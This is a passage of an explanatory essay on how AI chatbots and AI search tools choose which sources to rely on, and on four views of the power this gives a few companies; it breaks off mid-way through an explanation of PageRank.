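# When a few AI systems decide which sources are credible: the power it creates and the alternatives

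## How AI systems decide which sources to rely on

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and AI search tools such as the summaries that Google puts above its search results, answer questions in their own words, drawing on some publishers, institutions and people and leaving out others. A credibility ranking is any process that favours some sources over others as more reliable, and a ranker is the system or body that does the ranking. Search engines, fact-checkers and firms that rate news outlets all ranked sources before chatbots existed. Now one system picks the sources, reads them and writes the answer, and a handful of companies run the systems most people use. Researchers, publishers and regulators disagree about how much power this gives those companies and what, if anything, to do about it.

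Source credibility is how much a source deserves to be believed. It is separate from whether any one claim is true, since even a careful agency can make a mistake.

### From question to citation

Suppose a chemical plant has leaked into a river, and a week later someone in a town downstream asks a chatbot whether the tap water is safe. The state environmental agency and a university laboratory have published different test results. The plant's owner has issued a statement, the local newspaper has run an investigation, and residents are discussing the leak on Reddit. The answer depends on which of these sources the chatbot uses, and several stages in producing that answer can make each source more or less likely to be used.

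The first influence on which sources a chatbot relies on is its training data. A language model, the program that writes the chatbot's text, learns from a large collection of text that its developer gathered before the leak. The model therefore contains nothing about the leak, but it does contain associations between topics and names. These associations are probably strong for an agency with thousands of public pages and weak for a small newspaper that has a paywall or blocks AI companies' crawlers (the programs that copy web pages).

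The system then either searches the web or answers from training alone. According to Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, a 2026 article from the search-marketing trade press, OpenAI's free and cheaper models are more likely to skip the search, because searching costs money. An answer without a search may show no sources, even though it draws on a great many from training. Google similarly shows an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results, for some queries and not others. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025 and got an overview for 51.5% of those that represent real users' searches. In smaller sets of sensitive and time-bound queries, the rate was 93.8% for political questions and 8.1% for trending ones. A question about the leak might well produce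 no overview on the first day and a confidently worded one a month later.

When a chatbot does search, it seldom passes on the user's exact words. The model writes several queries, called fan-out queries, and their wording already favours some sources. Including the word "official" tends to bring up the agency, while "residents" tends to bring up Reddit. Suganthan Mohanadasan studied ChatGPT's network traffic and found that 21 of 27 initial queries contained brand names the user had not typed, according to Search Engine Journal. Asked for the best AI note-taking app, ChatGPT began by searching for Notion AI, Otter, Fireflies and several others by name. It cited brands that appeared in its queries 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for pages it merely fetched. Mohanadasan used a single account in Dubai in July 2026 and asked mostly about software, so this is weak evidence about news. Still,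 it shows how an association from training can do much to determine which sources the system cites before it opens any pages.

Retrieval is the step in which the system searches for and fetches pages. It uses an index, a stored and searchable copy of the web, and the chatbot inherits the ranking set by the index's owner. ChatGPT has historically used Microsoft's Bing. Independent tests suggest that it also draws on Google's results, possibly through companies that copy them, and OpenAI appears to be building its own index. If a choice by Microsoft lowers a local newspaper's ranking in Bing, the newspaper can therefore lose its place in an OpenAI product too.

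Many retrieval systems then re-rank the passages they have fetched, using another program to score how well each one fits the question and move the best matches up. Companies disclose little about this step, but it could affect which sources an answer relies on. For example, a line on the agency's page stating that the water meets federal standards fits the question very closely, while a long investigation into how the agency took its samples fits it less well, however good the investigation is.

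The model writes its answer from the pages that remain and leaves most of them out. In Mohanadasan's conversations, ChatGPT retrieved 3,554 pages and used 110 of them, about 3.1%, in its answers. The search firm Resoneo found that the number of different sites cited per response fell from 19 to 15 after the update to ChatGPT 5.3, while the number of pages retrieved was growing. Studies of AI search can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they count retrieved pages or cited ones.

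The last step is the citation, the link that the reader sees. Many readers don't click it. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. As 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, that is a little under half of those users. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate such habits. Those who do click are more likely than search engine users to say that they want to verify the news or find out about the source.

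### Searches restricted to named sites

The most direct evidence that a chatbot favours particular sources comes from the search queries it writes. Search engines accept an operator, "site:", which limits a search to one website or to a group of sites, such as those ending in .gov. ChatGPT began using it heavily in 2026. David Konitzny of Peec AI, a company whose software tracks how brands appear in AI answers, compared queries from before and after ChatGPT 5.6 became the default model. The operator appeared in roughly 0.3% of fan-out queries (the searches ChatGPT runs to answer a prompt) before the change and about 23% after it. The share of prompts that led to only one query fell from 94.0% to 43.5%, and the average number of sources retrieved rose from about 12 to 24.

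Chris Long of the consultancy Nectiv got a much higher figure, finding the operator in 64% of queries across about 4,000 prompts. The average number of queries per prompt had risen to 7.61, from 2.17 in Long's 2025 data. The gap between 23% and 64% probably has more to do with method than with any change in ChatGPT. Nectiv collects its queries through OpenAI's programming interface. Search Engine Journal notes that several other tools read them from the consumer product, which is closer to what ordinary users get. Nectiv also tested the standard version, 5.6 Sol, while people on the free plan get a cheaper variant, Luna.

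All of these numbers come from search marketing firms and consultants, who have a commercial interest in showing that AI search is important and changing fast. Product pages made up 16.39% of the pages retrieved in Peec AI's data, which suggests that many of the questions were about shopping, so the rate for news could be quite different. The increase itself is more certain than its size, because people using different tools and samples all found one.

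ChatGPT names different sites for different kinds of questions. It often confines searches for opinions and product reviews to Reddit, and searches for prices and specifications to the manufacturer or a large retailer. On legal and medical matters it leans towards government sites. When Search Engine Journal's author ran one batch of roughly 20 legal prompts, every citation went to a .gov address, although law firms' blogs usually dominate ordinary search results on such topics. For the question about tap water, a similar pattern would favour the state agency over the newspaper, which is good if the agency's tests are sound but bad if the newspaper is questioning those very tests.

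The article interprets the operator as a spam filter, since judging an unknown page takes time and computing power, and searching only well-known sites avoids that work. It also concedes that OpenAI may simply be saving money, which would look the same from outside. There is some evidence that the model doesn't assess trustworthiness in any deep way. Malte Landwehr, another analyst, found ChatGPT repeatedly searching census.com for information about a startup named Census, whose real address is getcensus.com. There was no real site at census.com and the address was for sale, so anyone could have bought it and filled it with false prices or a fake support number. The query relied on a guess about which address belonged to the startup, and such guesses are least reliable for small organisations that left little trace in training, as is likely for a small-town newspaper too.

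### A ranking that nobody wrote down

Few AI systems appear to have an explicit list of source ratings like the one a firm that rates news outlets can print. Their ranking of sources is mostly a by-product of the text used in training, the index that supplies the pages, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the licences under which some publishers let AI companies use their work. A developer can add an explicit preference to the system prompt, which takes effect in every conversation at once, but some sources rank higher even without such an instruction.

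Access rules can affect which sources an AI system uses, regardless of their quality. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were significantly less likely to retrieve websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though the system still had access to their content. Reputable publishers often block such crawlers. If they do so to protect their income, they may also be losing their place in the answers to weaker sources. The same study found that Google's AI tools retrieved significantly more material from sites that Google owns than its traditional search did, and less from popular websites and from government and educational institutions.

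That last result and the reports of ChatGPT turning to .gov addresses can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. The trade studies compared ChatGPT in mid-2026 with its own earlier behaviour, while Grossman and colleagues compared two Google AI products in December 2025 with Google's ordinary results. Together, the findings suggest that AI systems differ in which sources they favour, and that the same institution can gain from one company's update while losing from another company's design.

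### What it means to be an authority

A chatbot that picks sources for millions of people has some kind of authority over what they believe, but philosophers and information scientists use the word "authority" in several senses. In an influential account, *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983), the librarianship scholar Patrick Wilson defined "cognitive authority" as influence on one's thoughts "that one would consciously recognize as proper". Authority in this sense is a relation between at least two parties. It comes in degrees and applies only within some range of questions. It differs from expertise, because even the world's leading expert on river chemistry has no cognitive authority if nobody knows about that expertise.

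Philosophers more often speak of epistemic authority, standing that gives other people a reason to believe what one tells them. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) distinguishes belief-based, objective and combined definitions. On a belief-based definition, A is an authority for S if S believes that A is in a substantially better position to know about the subject. An objective definition requires that A really be in that position, and a combined definition requires both. The choice of definition matters for chatbots because people may be wrong about which ones are in a better position to know. They may rely for years on a chatbot that ranks sources poorly, or ignore one that ranks them well.

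Writers use the phrase "de facto authority" in nearly opposite ways. Jäger applies it to someone who actually is superior, whatever others think. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, apply it to AI systems that students trust in practice though no institution has authorised them. Their sense, being believed whether or not one deserves it, is more useful for chatbots. They point out that a student who disputes a teacher's judgment can consult another teacher or a textbook, and that the teacher is accountable for mistakes. A student who gets the same judgment from a chatbot has no comparable way to have the system corrected.

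Philosophers disagree about how much a person should defer to an authority. Joseph Raz, writing about political authority, argued that a legitimate authority's directives give people "preemptive" reasons, which replace their own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. On this view, someone who accepts the chatbot as an authority on the water should adopt its answer and stop weighing the agency against the newspaper. Jäger thinks that this gives the authority too much weight. Zagzebski herself allows that trust can lapse, and uses the case of a once sensible doctor who one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day. Thomas Grundmann, who also defends preemption, lists checks that a layperson can make without expertise, including whether other authorities disagree. A chatbot can hinder that check by blending the agency's and the laboratory's results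 into a single account, or by leaving the laboratory out, because the reader then never learns that they disagreed.

Jäger observes that authority, on the belief-based definition, is not transitive. A may be an authority for B, and B for C, even though A is not an authority for C. Someone who distrusts the state agency might reject its assurance on the agency's own website but accept the same assurance from a chatbot, which gives the agency credibility that the reader would otherwise have denied it.

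It is debatable whether software can be an authority in the full sense. Jäger allows that instruments and theories have authority, but suggests that the authority of the people behind them is more fundamental. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who all work at Google and mostly in its DeepMind laboratory, set aside whether a model can hold justified beliefs and look at its effects. They write that language models already "curate the information we receive". Those effects are probably a sufficient basis for examining questions about power.

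In the Reuters Institute's data from 45 markets, 33% of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess the reliability of a news source. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from AI, compared with 17% of non-users. That difference could mean that experience builds trust, or only that people who distrust chatbots avoid them.

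### Few rankers and few sources

Arguments about concentration often confuse the number of AI systems that choose sources for readers with the number of sources each system favours. A single chatbot used by every reader in a country could spread its citations over ten thousand outlets, but the company running it could still change what everyone reads. If a hundred rival chatbots all cited the same ten outlets, no company would have that power, but readers still wouldn't see the local newspaper. A concentration index computed from citations measures the spread of sources and leaves out the number of AI systems.

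The remedies differ accordingly. New competitors would do little for the newspaper if they all rented the same search index. A rule that made the dominant chatbot cite more widely would help the newspaper, but the chatbot's owner could still change the mix of sources with the next update. ChatGPT 5.6 shows how many people such an update can affect. More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users are on the free plan, according to an estimate that Search Engine Journal cites, so one change of default model altered how the system finds sources for most of its users at about the same time.

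Counting rankers is harder than counting companies. Grossman and colleagues compared three Google products (ordinary search, AI Overviews and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash) by Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. The averages ran from 0.11 to 0.18, which means two or three links in common for two lists of ten. Some of the difference is noise, since AI Overviews also vary between two runs of the same query, and the measure counts two pages from one newspaper as different sources. Even so, Google seems to be running at least three distinct rankers. Conversely, chatbots from separate companies sometimes draw on one company's index.

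### Who uses these tools, and who supplies them

Few people rely mainly on chatbots for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% said they never do, and 1% said they prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7% to 10%, with 1% of people naming AI as their main source. Press Gazette, using the institute's data, reports no rise in Britain or the United States. This seems to conflict with Pew's figures, but the surveys asked different questions, and a person who "sometimes" gets news from a chatbot may not have done so in a given week.

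Many more people use generative AI to get information of any kind than to get news. In the nine countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), 38% of respondents had used it to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026). The earlier survey covered six countries, so the growth is approximate. A question about tap water could count as either news or general information, so the figures for news alone probably understate how often chatbots choose sources on public matters.

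More people come across AI summaries in search results, without looking for them, than use chatbots. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. In June, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reported that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, while 49% use chatbots.

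OpenAI leads among chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 34% of people in six countries used a generative AI tool every week and 22% used ChatGPT, or about two in three of the weekly users. Some of them also used Gemini or another rival. Google's strength is its search page. By March 2026 it had introduced AI Overviews in every market in the institute's global news survey except France. In those markets, people who search with Google get its AI's choice of sources by default, unless they add "-AI" to the query or switch to a separate tab.

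## Four views of the power to rank sources

A few companies choose sources for a great many readers, and whether that is a problem depends partly on how one sees a ranker. On the deference view, a ranker is an expert adviser, so it should be accurate, and it doesn't much matter how many others there are. On the editorial view, it is a publisher, which the government should leave alone and competitors should keep honest. On the public-rules view, a ranker with that many readers has a kind of public power and owes reasons to the people it ranks. On the many-rankers view, no company or government should hold such a position at all. Most of the arguments are older than chatbots and come from philosophers writing about expert testimony and lawyers arguing about Google's search results. Some of them fit a system that writes its own answers better than others do.

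### Deferring to good judges

The deference view starts from the fact that people have to decide whom to trust, because nobody has time to learn enough chemistry, medicine and law to check every claim that matters to them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two apparent experts who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about their field than most people do, knows a good deal about it in absolute terms, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions.

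Residents of the town downstream of the chemical leak can't assess the agency's chemistry or the laboratory's, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can still use. They can watch the two sides argue and notice whether one keeps answering objections while the other doesn't. They can find out how many other experts agree with each side. They can also find out how "meta-experts", people who assess experts, rate each side, including through degrees and accreditations. They can look for interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Finally, they can look at track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa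 Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can check the prediction.

Goldman's paper is about people who choose between experts for themselves. It doesn't defend leaving the choice to a few companies, but one could build such a defence from its arguments. Readers need expert help and often choose their experts badly. If a ranker were better than they are at telling good sources from bad, readers who deferred to it would end up with more true beliefs. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites for reliability, offers roughly this service. The quality of such rankers matters more than their number, because a second opinion adds something only if it is at least partly independent of the first. So a few good rankers are worth having, but adding more may bring no benefit.

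Goldman supports the point about second opinions with a short piece of probability theory. Let H be the claim that the water is safe, and suppose that a source X asserts it. How far this should move a listener depends on a likelihood ratio:

P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)

If another source, Y, then asserts H as well, the listener should multiply that ratio by another one, which takes X's assertion as given:

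P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in this second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right.

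Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot calls the water safe in 80% of cases where it is safe and in 20% of cases where it isn't. A resident who began at even odds should be 80% confident that the water is safe after one chatbot says so, and about 94% confident if a second, equally accurate chatbot with independent errors agrees. If the second chatbot merely reproduces the first one's judgment, the resident should stay at 80%, however many more copies agree. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle, arguing that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that agreement between sources that aren't independent can sometimes count as evidence. That seems possible. For example, if people who are good at spotting reliable sources decide to copy X, their decision is some evidence that X is reliable. It is less clear that this applies when two models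 have simply learned from the same text.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, raises a more basic difficulty. Levy accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are good signs of expertise and that people use them, but argues that using them well takes expertise that laypeople lack. A well-prepared industry spokesperson can outshine a scientist in debate. Counting the experts on each side requires knowing whether they agree for good reasons, and scientists routinely depend on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors often can't replicate each other's work. How much of this dependence is healthy varies from field to field, and only an insider can tell. People who reject climate science can thus dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and most listeners can't judge the accusation. Levy concludes that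 laypeople use the evidence only to extend trust they already have, which helps those who already trust the right people and leads the rest further astray.

This weakens the idea that readers can pick a good ranker by themselves, but it may strengthen the case for having one, since people who can't sort experts have more to gain from a system that can. They would still need some way of knowing that the system is good. Track records are the most promising answer, because outsiders can check them on everyone's behalf. If later tests show that the town's water was unsafe, a researcher can check which sources each chatbot relied on. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that trust in AI systems should depend on demonstrable competence and openness to being proved wrong. But many disputes never produce a result that everyone can see, and in those cases people who follow the deference view would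 be relying on a system that nobody can easily check.

### Ranking as editorial judgement

Lawyers defending Google have compared its search results to a newspaper's front page. Volokh and Falk (2012), in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, a white paper that Google commissioned, based this argument on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court held that Florida couldn't force a newspaper to print replies from political candidates it had criticised. The freedom to speak includes the freedom to decide what to leave out, and later rulings applied this to a parade organiser and a utility company's mailings. Volokh and Falk argue that a search engine makes the same sort of decision when it selects and orders links, so the government may not dictate the order, even for the sake of fairness.

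Volokh and Falk don't think automation makes any difference. People wrote the algorithms, and Google's engineers made an editorial judgment when they decided to treat links from other sites as a sign of a page's value. Volokh and Falk also don't think it matters if the ranking hurts a competitor. Newspapers were free to print television listings even if this hurt sales of *TV Guide*, so in their view Google is free to place its own local listings above those of the review site Yelp. They warn that a government with the power to reorder results about restaurants would have the same power over the results for "is global warming happening".

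Besides this legal argument, the editorial view includes a practical one, that competition is the proper remedy for bad ranking. Volokh and Falk note that search companies want users to come back, so they try to show them what they will find useful. Any ranking has to favour some pages over others, and on this view users who dislike one company's choices can switch to a rival.

Two federal trial courts had already accepted much of the legal half of the argument. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a company that sold advertising on highly ranked websites sued after Google lowered its ranking. An Oklahoma court dismissed the claim, describing Google's rankings as "constitutionally protected opinions". In *Langdon v. Google* (2007), a Delaware court refused to order Google and Microsoft to list a man's website prominently. These decisions make it hard for a website to win damages for a low ranking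 or a court order to raise it. They don't bind other courts, and neither concerned a law requiring a company to explain its rankings or hear complaints about them.

The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether the laws were valid, because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. The majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state can't override those choices just to achieve a better balance of views. It didn't decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users do online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human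 has made any expressive choice if a platform's owners hand the decisions to an AI model.

None of these cases was about an AI answer, and their reasoning applies to some parts of one better than others. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it looks more like a speaker than a list of links does. But Volokh and Falk's point about automation relies on people having decided how the algorithm should judge a page, whereas much of a language model's ranking was nobody's decision. Their argument fits a written instruction to prefer government websites well, but fits a habit the model picked up from its training text less well. However, they also argue that speech deserves protection because of its value to readers, which doesn't depend on who or what made the selection. American law may well protect some parts of an AI system's ranking more strongly than others.

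A 2007 exchange between the law professors Oren Bracha and Eric Goldman (not the philosopher Goldman) shows where the editorial view is most open to challenge. Bracha and Frank Pasquale had drafted an article, published in 2008, that called for regulation of search engines. Goldman criticised it and posted his ensuing correspondence with Bracha. In *Bracha Responds re. Search Engine Regulation* (2007), Goldman proposes replacing "search engine" with "newspaper editor" throughout Bracha's argument and seeing whether anything changes. Newspaper readers, like search engine users, don't know how the items they see were chosen.

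Bracha answered that a handful of companies controlled most of the search market, which made them more worrying than newspapers. Kevin Sours, a correspondent, agreed, writing that anyone with a web business had to stay in Google's favor or have no business. Eric Goldman thought this a weak distinction, because local newspapers had also faced little competition at the time of *Tornillo*. Mike Madison, who comes from a newspaper family, agreed that a single paper effectively had a monopoly in many American cities. The legal argument for the editorial view therefore doesn't seem to need a competitive market, but the practical argument does, because rivals can't correct a ranking if readers have no real alternative.

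Bracha also accused search companies of inconsistency. They claimed immunity as mere conduits, like a telephone company, when they were sued over material they linked to, but claimed the rights of a publisher when someone proposed to regulate their rankings. Bracha thought most people saw Google as a conduit. Eric Goldman predicted that people would soon recognise search engines as active mediators of content, and an AI summary written in Google's own product makes it easier to see Google that way. But an AI company that insists its answers are its own speech may find it harder to disclaim responsibility for them.

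### Power that answers to public rules

The case for public rules is nearly as old as Google. Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued in *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, that search engines systematically give prominence to some kinds of site and exclude others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They saw this as a political matter because people had come to use the web to find information and debate public questions. They doubted that the market would correct the bias and proposed public oversight and more transparency about algorithms (Granka, 2010), but search then developed largely without either.

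One reply is that search engines have much less power over people's beliefs than this suggests. *Does Google shape what we know?* argues that search engines "do not shape our attention, they only channel it". Other media supply the content, search engines direct people to it, and users' own behaviour helps determine what comes up. This distinction made good sense for a page of links, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, which both selects the sources and supplies the words people read.

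Bracha and Pasquale's argument depends less on how much influence a ranker has than on whether anyone can find out how it uses that influence. Eric Goldman objected mainly that they had little evidence of search companies deliberately suppressing particular sites for bad reasons, and Bracha conceded this. But only the company knows how its ranking works, trade secrecy law helps it keep that secret, and courts that dismiss every lawsuit over rankings ensure that no evidence comes out in litigation. Bracha borrowed an account of how legal disputes arise, in which people must first recognise that someone has wronged them, then identify who did it, and only then make a claim. A newspaper that vanishes from search results may never get past the first step. The argument is that concentrated power is suspect when it works in secret, and that because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is abusing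 it, some trustworthy body must be able to inspect how the company ranks sites. Whether to restrict what companies do with their rankings then depends on what the inspection finds. British and EU rules now go some way towards this kind of oversight.

Public bodies can serve private interests too, which may be the best reason for caution. In the Eric Goldman exchange, Madison recalled the Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970, which let two papers in one city combine their advertising, printing and distribution while keeping separate newsrooms. Nearly 30 pairs of papers eventually did so. Critics at the time saw the law as the work of big media companies, and by Madison's account it did little to save competing daily papers in most cities. Supporters of public rules can answer that inspection is a more modest step than deciding which businesses may combine, and that it does not change the ranking.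 This is a fair answer, but it gets weaker once an inspector has to say what a good ranking would look like.

### An epistemic constitution

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) tries to say what the standards for judging sources should be. The name recalls Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles about harm, honesty and helpfulness. Loi wants similar principles for how AI systems weigh evidence, judge sources and express uncertainty. Loi argues that systems already follow some policy on these matters, but nobody can properly inspect or challenge it because nobody has written it down.

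The proposal grew out of tests in which Loi gave AI models the same argument under different names. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave a national-security argument an average rating of 0.64 when it came from College Republicans and 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument got almost the same rating under both names (0.72 and 0.74). One plausible explanation is that the model marked down an argument that seemed out of character for its supposed author. A general preference for one group over the other can't explain both results.

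In a smaller audit, Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent in how it rated arguments attributed to politicians who would usually oppose them. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on debt when the text was attributed to a Social Democratic leader, because the position didn't match the party's usual one. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit when the text was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because such a change of mind made the case more convincing. The model ended one conversation by writing that only the reasoning should count, and another by writing that it is important to consider the source. The audit had just 26 runs, and most presented all the names within one conversation, so it is better evidence of inconsistent reasoning than of any general bias.

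Loi rejects the obvious remedy of making models ignore who is speaking, because ignoring sources is itself a policy, and often a poor one. It works for a mathematical proof, which anyone with the training can check line by line, but most claims are testimony, which the listener can't check directly. A chatbot can't repeat the laboratory's water tests, so it matters who carried them out and who paid for them. The source can matter even more when people speak against their own interests. If the owner of the plant admits that the leak was larger than first reported, the admission carries more weight than the same claim from a competitor, because it is likely to harm the owner.

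Loi attaches conditions to this. The owner must have made the statement, the statement must actually harm the owner's interests, and there must be enough context to judge it, since people sometimes admit a small fault to seem honest about a larger one. A model should also predict what a source will say from that source's record, because a model that relied on stereotypes would misjudge the groups that its training data misrepresents.

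Loi uses "Platonic" for the approach that fixes correct judgment in advance and ignores sources by default. The alternative, "Liberal" in the constitutional rather than party-political sense, sets procedures and lets conclusions differ. Under its test, which comes from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a policy for forming beliefs is acceptable if nobody who wants inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. For instance, a newspaper could reasonably reject a policy of marking it down for undisclosed reasons.

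Eight principles follow from the test:

- Transparency: the system states its reasons, including its judgments about sources, without presenting them as a verified record of how it reached its answer.
- Costly signal crediting: it gives extra weight to statements that cost the speaker something, where the cost is a reason to believe them.
- Challenge-responsiveness: it meets objections with reasons.
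- Revisability: it changes its approach when given good grounds, and not merely because a user keeps pushing.
- Calibration: it expresses as much confidence as the evidence warrants.
- Provenance: it distinguishes what it got from training, from inference, from the conversation and from a search.
- Representation fairness: it describes opposing positions in a way that their holders would recognise.
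- Gaming resistance: its judgments stay the same when only the wording of a question changes.

Loi also proposes that the system judge separately whether an argument is good, whether its source is credible, and whether the source really made it. In the tests, models' written explanations seemed to mix these judgments, so that doubt about who wrote a text lowered the score for its reasoning.

Fixed rules could take sources into account by specifying when to credit expertise or an admission, but Loi replies that the list would never end, because what people and institutions stand to lose by speaking out of character varies so much. That is probably right, but flexibility makes a ranking harder to appeal. Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same constitution and reach different verdicts on the same source, so the local newspaper couldn't prove a breach just by showing that one chatbot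 ranks it low. Loi also leaves open how developers would build the principles into a model, and says the principles still have to be turned into standards an auditor could apply. People could use the constitution to challenge a ranking, but they would need some other institution to hear the challenge.

### No single ranker for everyone

On the many-rankers view, a ranker with near-universal reach is dangerous even if it is accurate and follows good rules. In 2020 a Stanford working group that included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama compared the large platforms' power over political debate to a loaded gun lying on a table. The people nearest the gun may not intend to use it, but the group thought it would be foolish to leave it there and trust whoever sits down next. The group doubted that breaking up the companies would work for long, because services that become more useful as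 more people join tend to grow large again. It also did not want a government to decide what people see. It proposed middleware, independent software that would let users choose who filters or ranks content on a platform. The companies could keep their platforms but would lose the power to rank for everyone.

Fukuyama and his co-authors had social media and search in mind, but AI answers add another premise to their argument, which is that readers may become less able to judge sources themselves. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, observe that AI can combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in one interface. If the agency's and the laboratory's results are already blended, a reader has no disagreement to think through. People also keep track of where they learned things, which psychologists call source monitoring. This lets them compare accounts and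 discount a source that has misled them before. A single fluent answer gives them less to compare and remember. Gutoreva and colleagues fear that people who habitually leave such work to AI will get worse at it, and cite research showing that people who rely heavily on automated recommendations are less likely to notice errors.

They accept that some loss of skill is harmless. People have handed mental work to writing and calculators for centuries, and their thinking has often changed without declining. They see the danger in handing over evaluation without new habits or safeguards to replace it, and they suggest requiring AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. A single company could do all of that, so their argument supports keeping readers active more directly than it supports having many rankers. This is also a position paper and doesn't test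 how AI summaries affect people, and the strength of its argument depends on how much readers compared sources before.

Levy would recognise a problem with letting people choose their ranker. If laypeople can't choose well between experts, they may be no better at choosing between rankers, and someone who already trusts the wrong people will probably pick a ranker that rates those people highly. In the river town, the plant's employees might choose a ranker that favours the company's statement, the residents' campaign might choose one that favours Reddit, and each side would grow more certain. A supporter of many rankers can reply that the aim is to limit the damage any one of them can do. A bad choice misleads the people who made it, but a dominant ranker's mistake misleads nearly everyone at once and leaves few people able to notice it.

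That reply is stronger if the groups still argue with each other. Loi draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people's bias towards their own side can be useful in a group, because each side finds the best evidence for its position and the others attack the weak points. Without the attacks, the bias does only harm. Having many rankers would therefore help most where their users regularly meet people who rely on other rankers.

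### Five questions that divide the views

Some of this disagreement is about values, which no experiment will settle. Even a poor ranking may deserve legal protection as speech, and a person may object to concentrated power that nobody has yet misused. But each view also depends on assumptions about how AI systems and their readers behave, and evidence can count against those assumptions.

1. Are the models independent judges? If models from different companies tend to be wrong about the same sources, a reader gains little by switching between them, which counts against the editorial view's trust in rivals. It also counts against the many-rankers view wherever the new rankers run on the same few models. If the models' errors are largely independent, competition already provides some of the checking that the public-rules view wants from regulators.

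2. Do they judge sources well? The deference view is in trouble if AI systems choose sources no better than readers do unaided, or if a famous name can make up for bad evidence. If they judge much better than the rankers people would choose for themselves, supporters of many rankers have to accept less accurate beliefs as the price of spreading the power.

3. Does ranking move readers and money? If it hardly affects what people believe or which publishers earn a living, the public-rules and many-rankers views are proposing remedies for a power that barely exists. If it has large effects and a publisher can't make up the loss elsewhere, it is harder to maintain, as the editorial view does, that an unhappy publisher or reader can simply turn to a rival.

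4. Who can capture the ranking? The deference view assumes that a good judge stays good, so it suffers if marketers, governments or the company's own commercial interests can tilt the results cheaply. If regulators turn out to be easier to capture than companies, that counts against the public-rules view.

5. Do the alternatives work? The many-rankers view loses much of its appeal if few people bother to choose a ranker, or if most of them choose one that flatters their opinions. The public-rules view does so if auditors can't recognise an unfair ranking or if appeals change nothing. If either alternative works at a reasonable cost, the deference view has less reason to settle for a few judges who answer to nobody, and the editorial view has less reason to wait for a competitor.

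## What search engines showed about the effects of ranking

Google has ranked sources for the public since 1998, long enough for researchers and regulators to test some of the claims people now make about chatbots. A search engine has power over readers if what it puts first changes what they believe, and over publishers if their income depends on the visitors it sends. The evidence is much stronger for power over publishers than for power over readers.

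### Links, raters and facts

Early search engines relied heavily on matching the words in a query to the words on a page, so a page could rise just by repeating popular words. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, added a measure of authority called PageRank. It counts a link from one page to another as a vote, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score. The formula, in its usual modern form, is:

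PR(A) = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × [PR(T₁) ÷ C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₖ) ÷ C(Tₖ)]

PR(A) is the score of page A, N is the total number of pages, T₁ to Tₖ are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. The constant d is usually 0.85. With that value, a page's score is the share of time a person would spend on it if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

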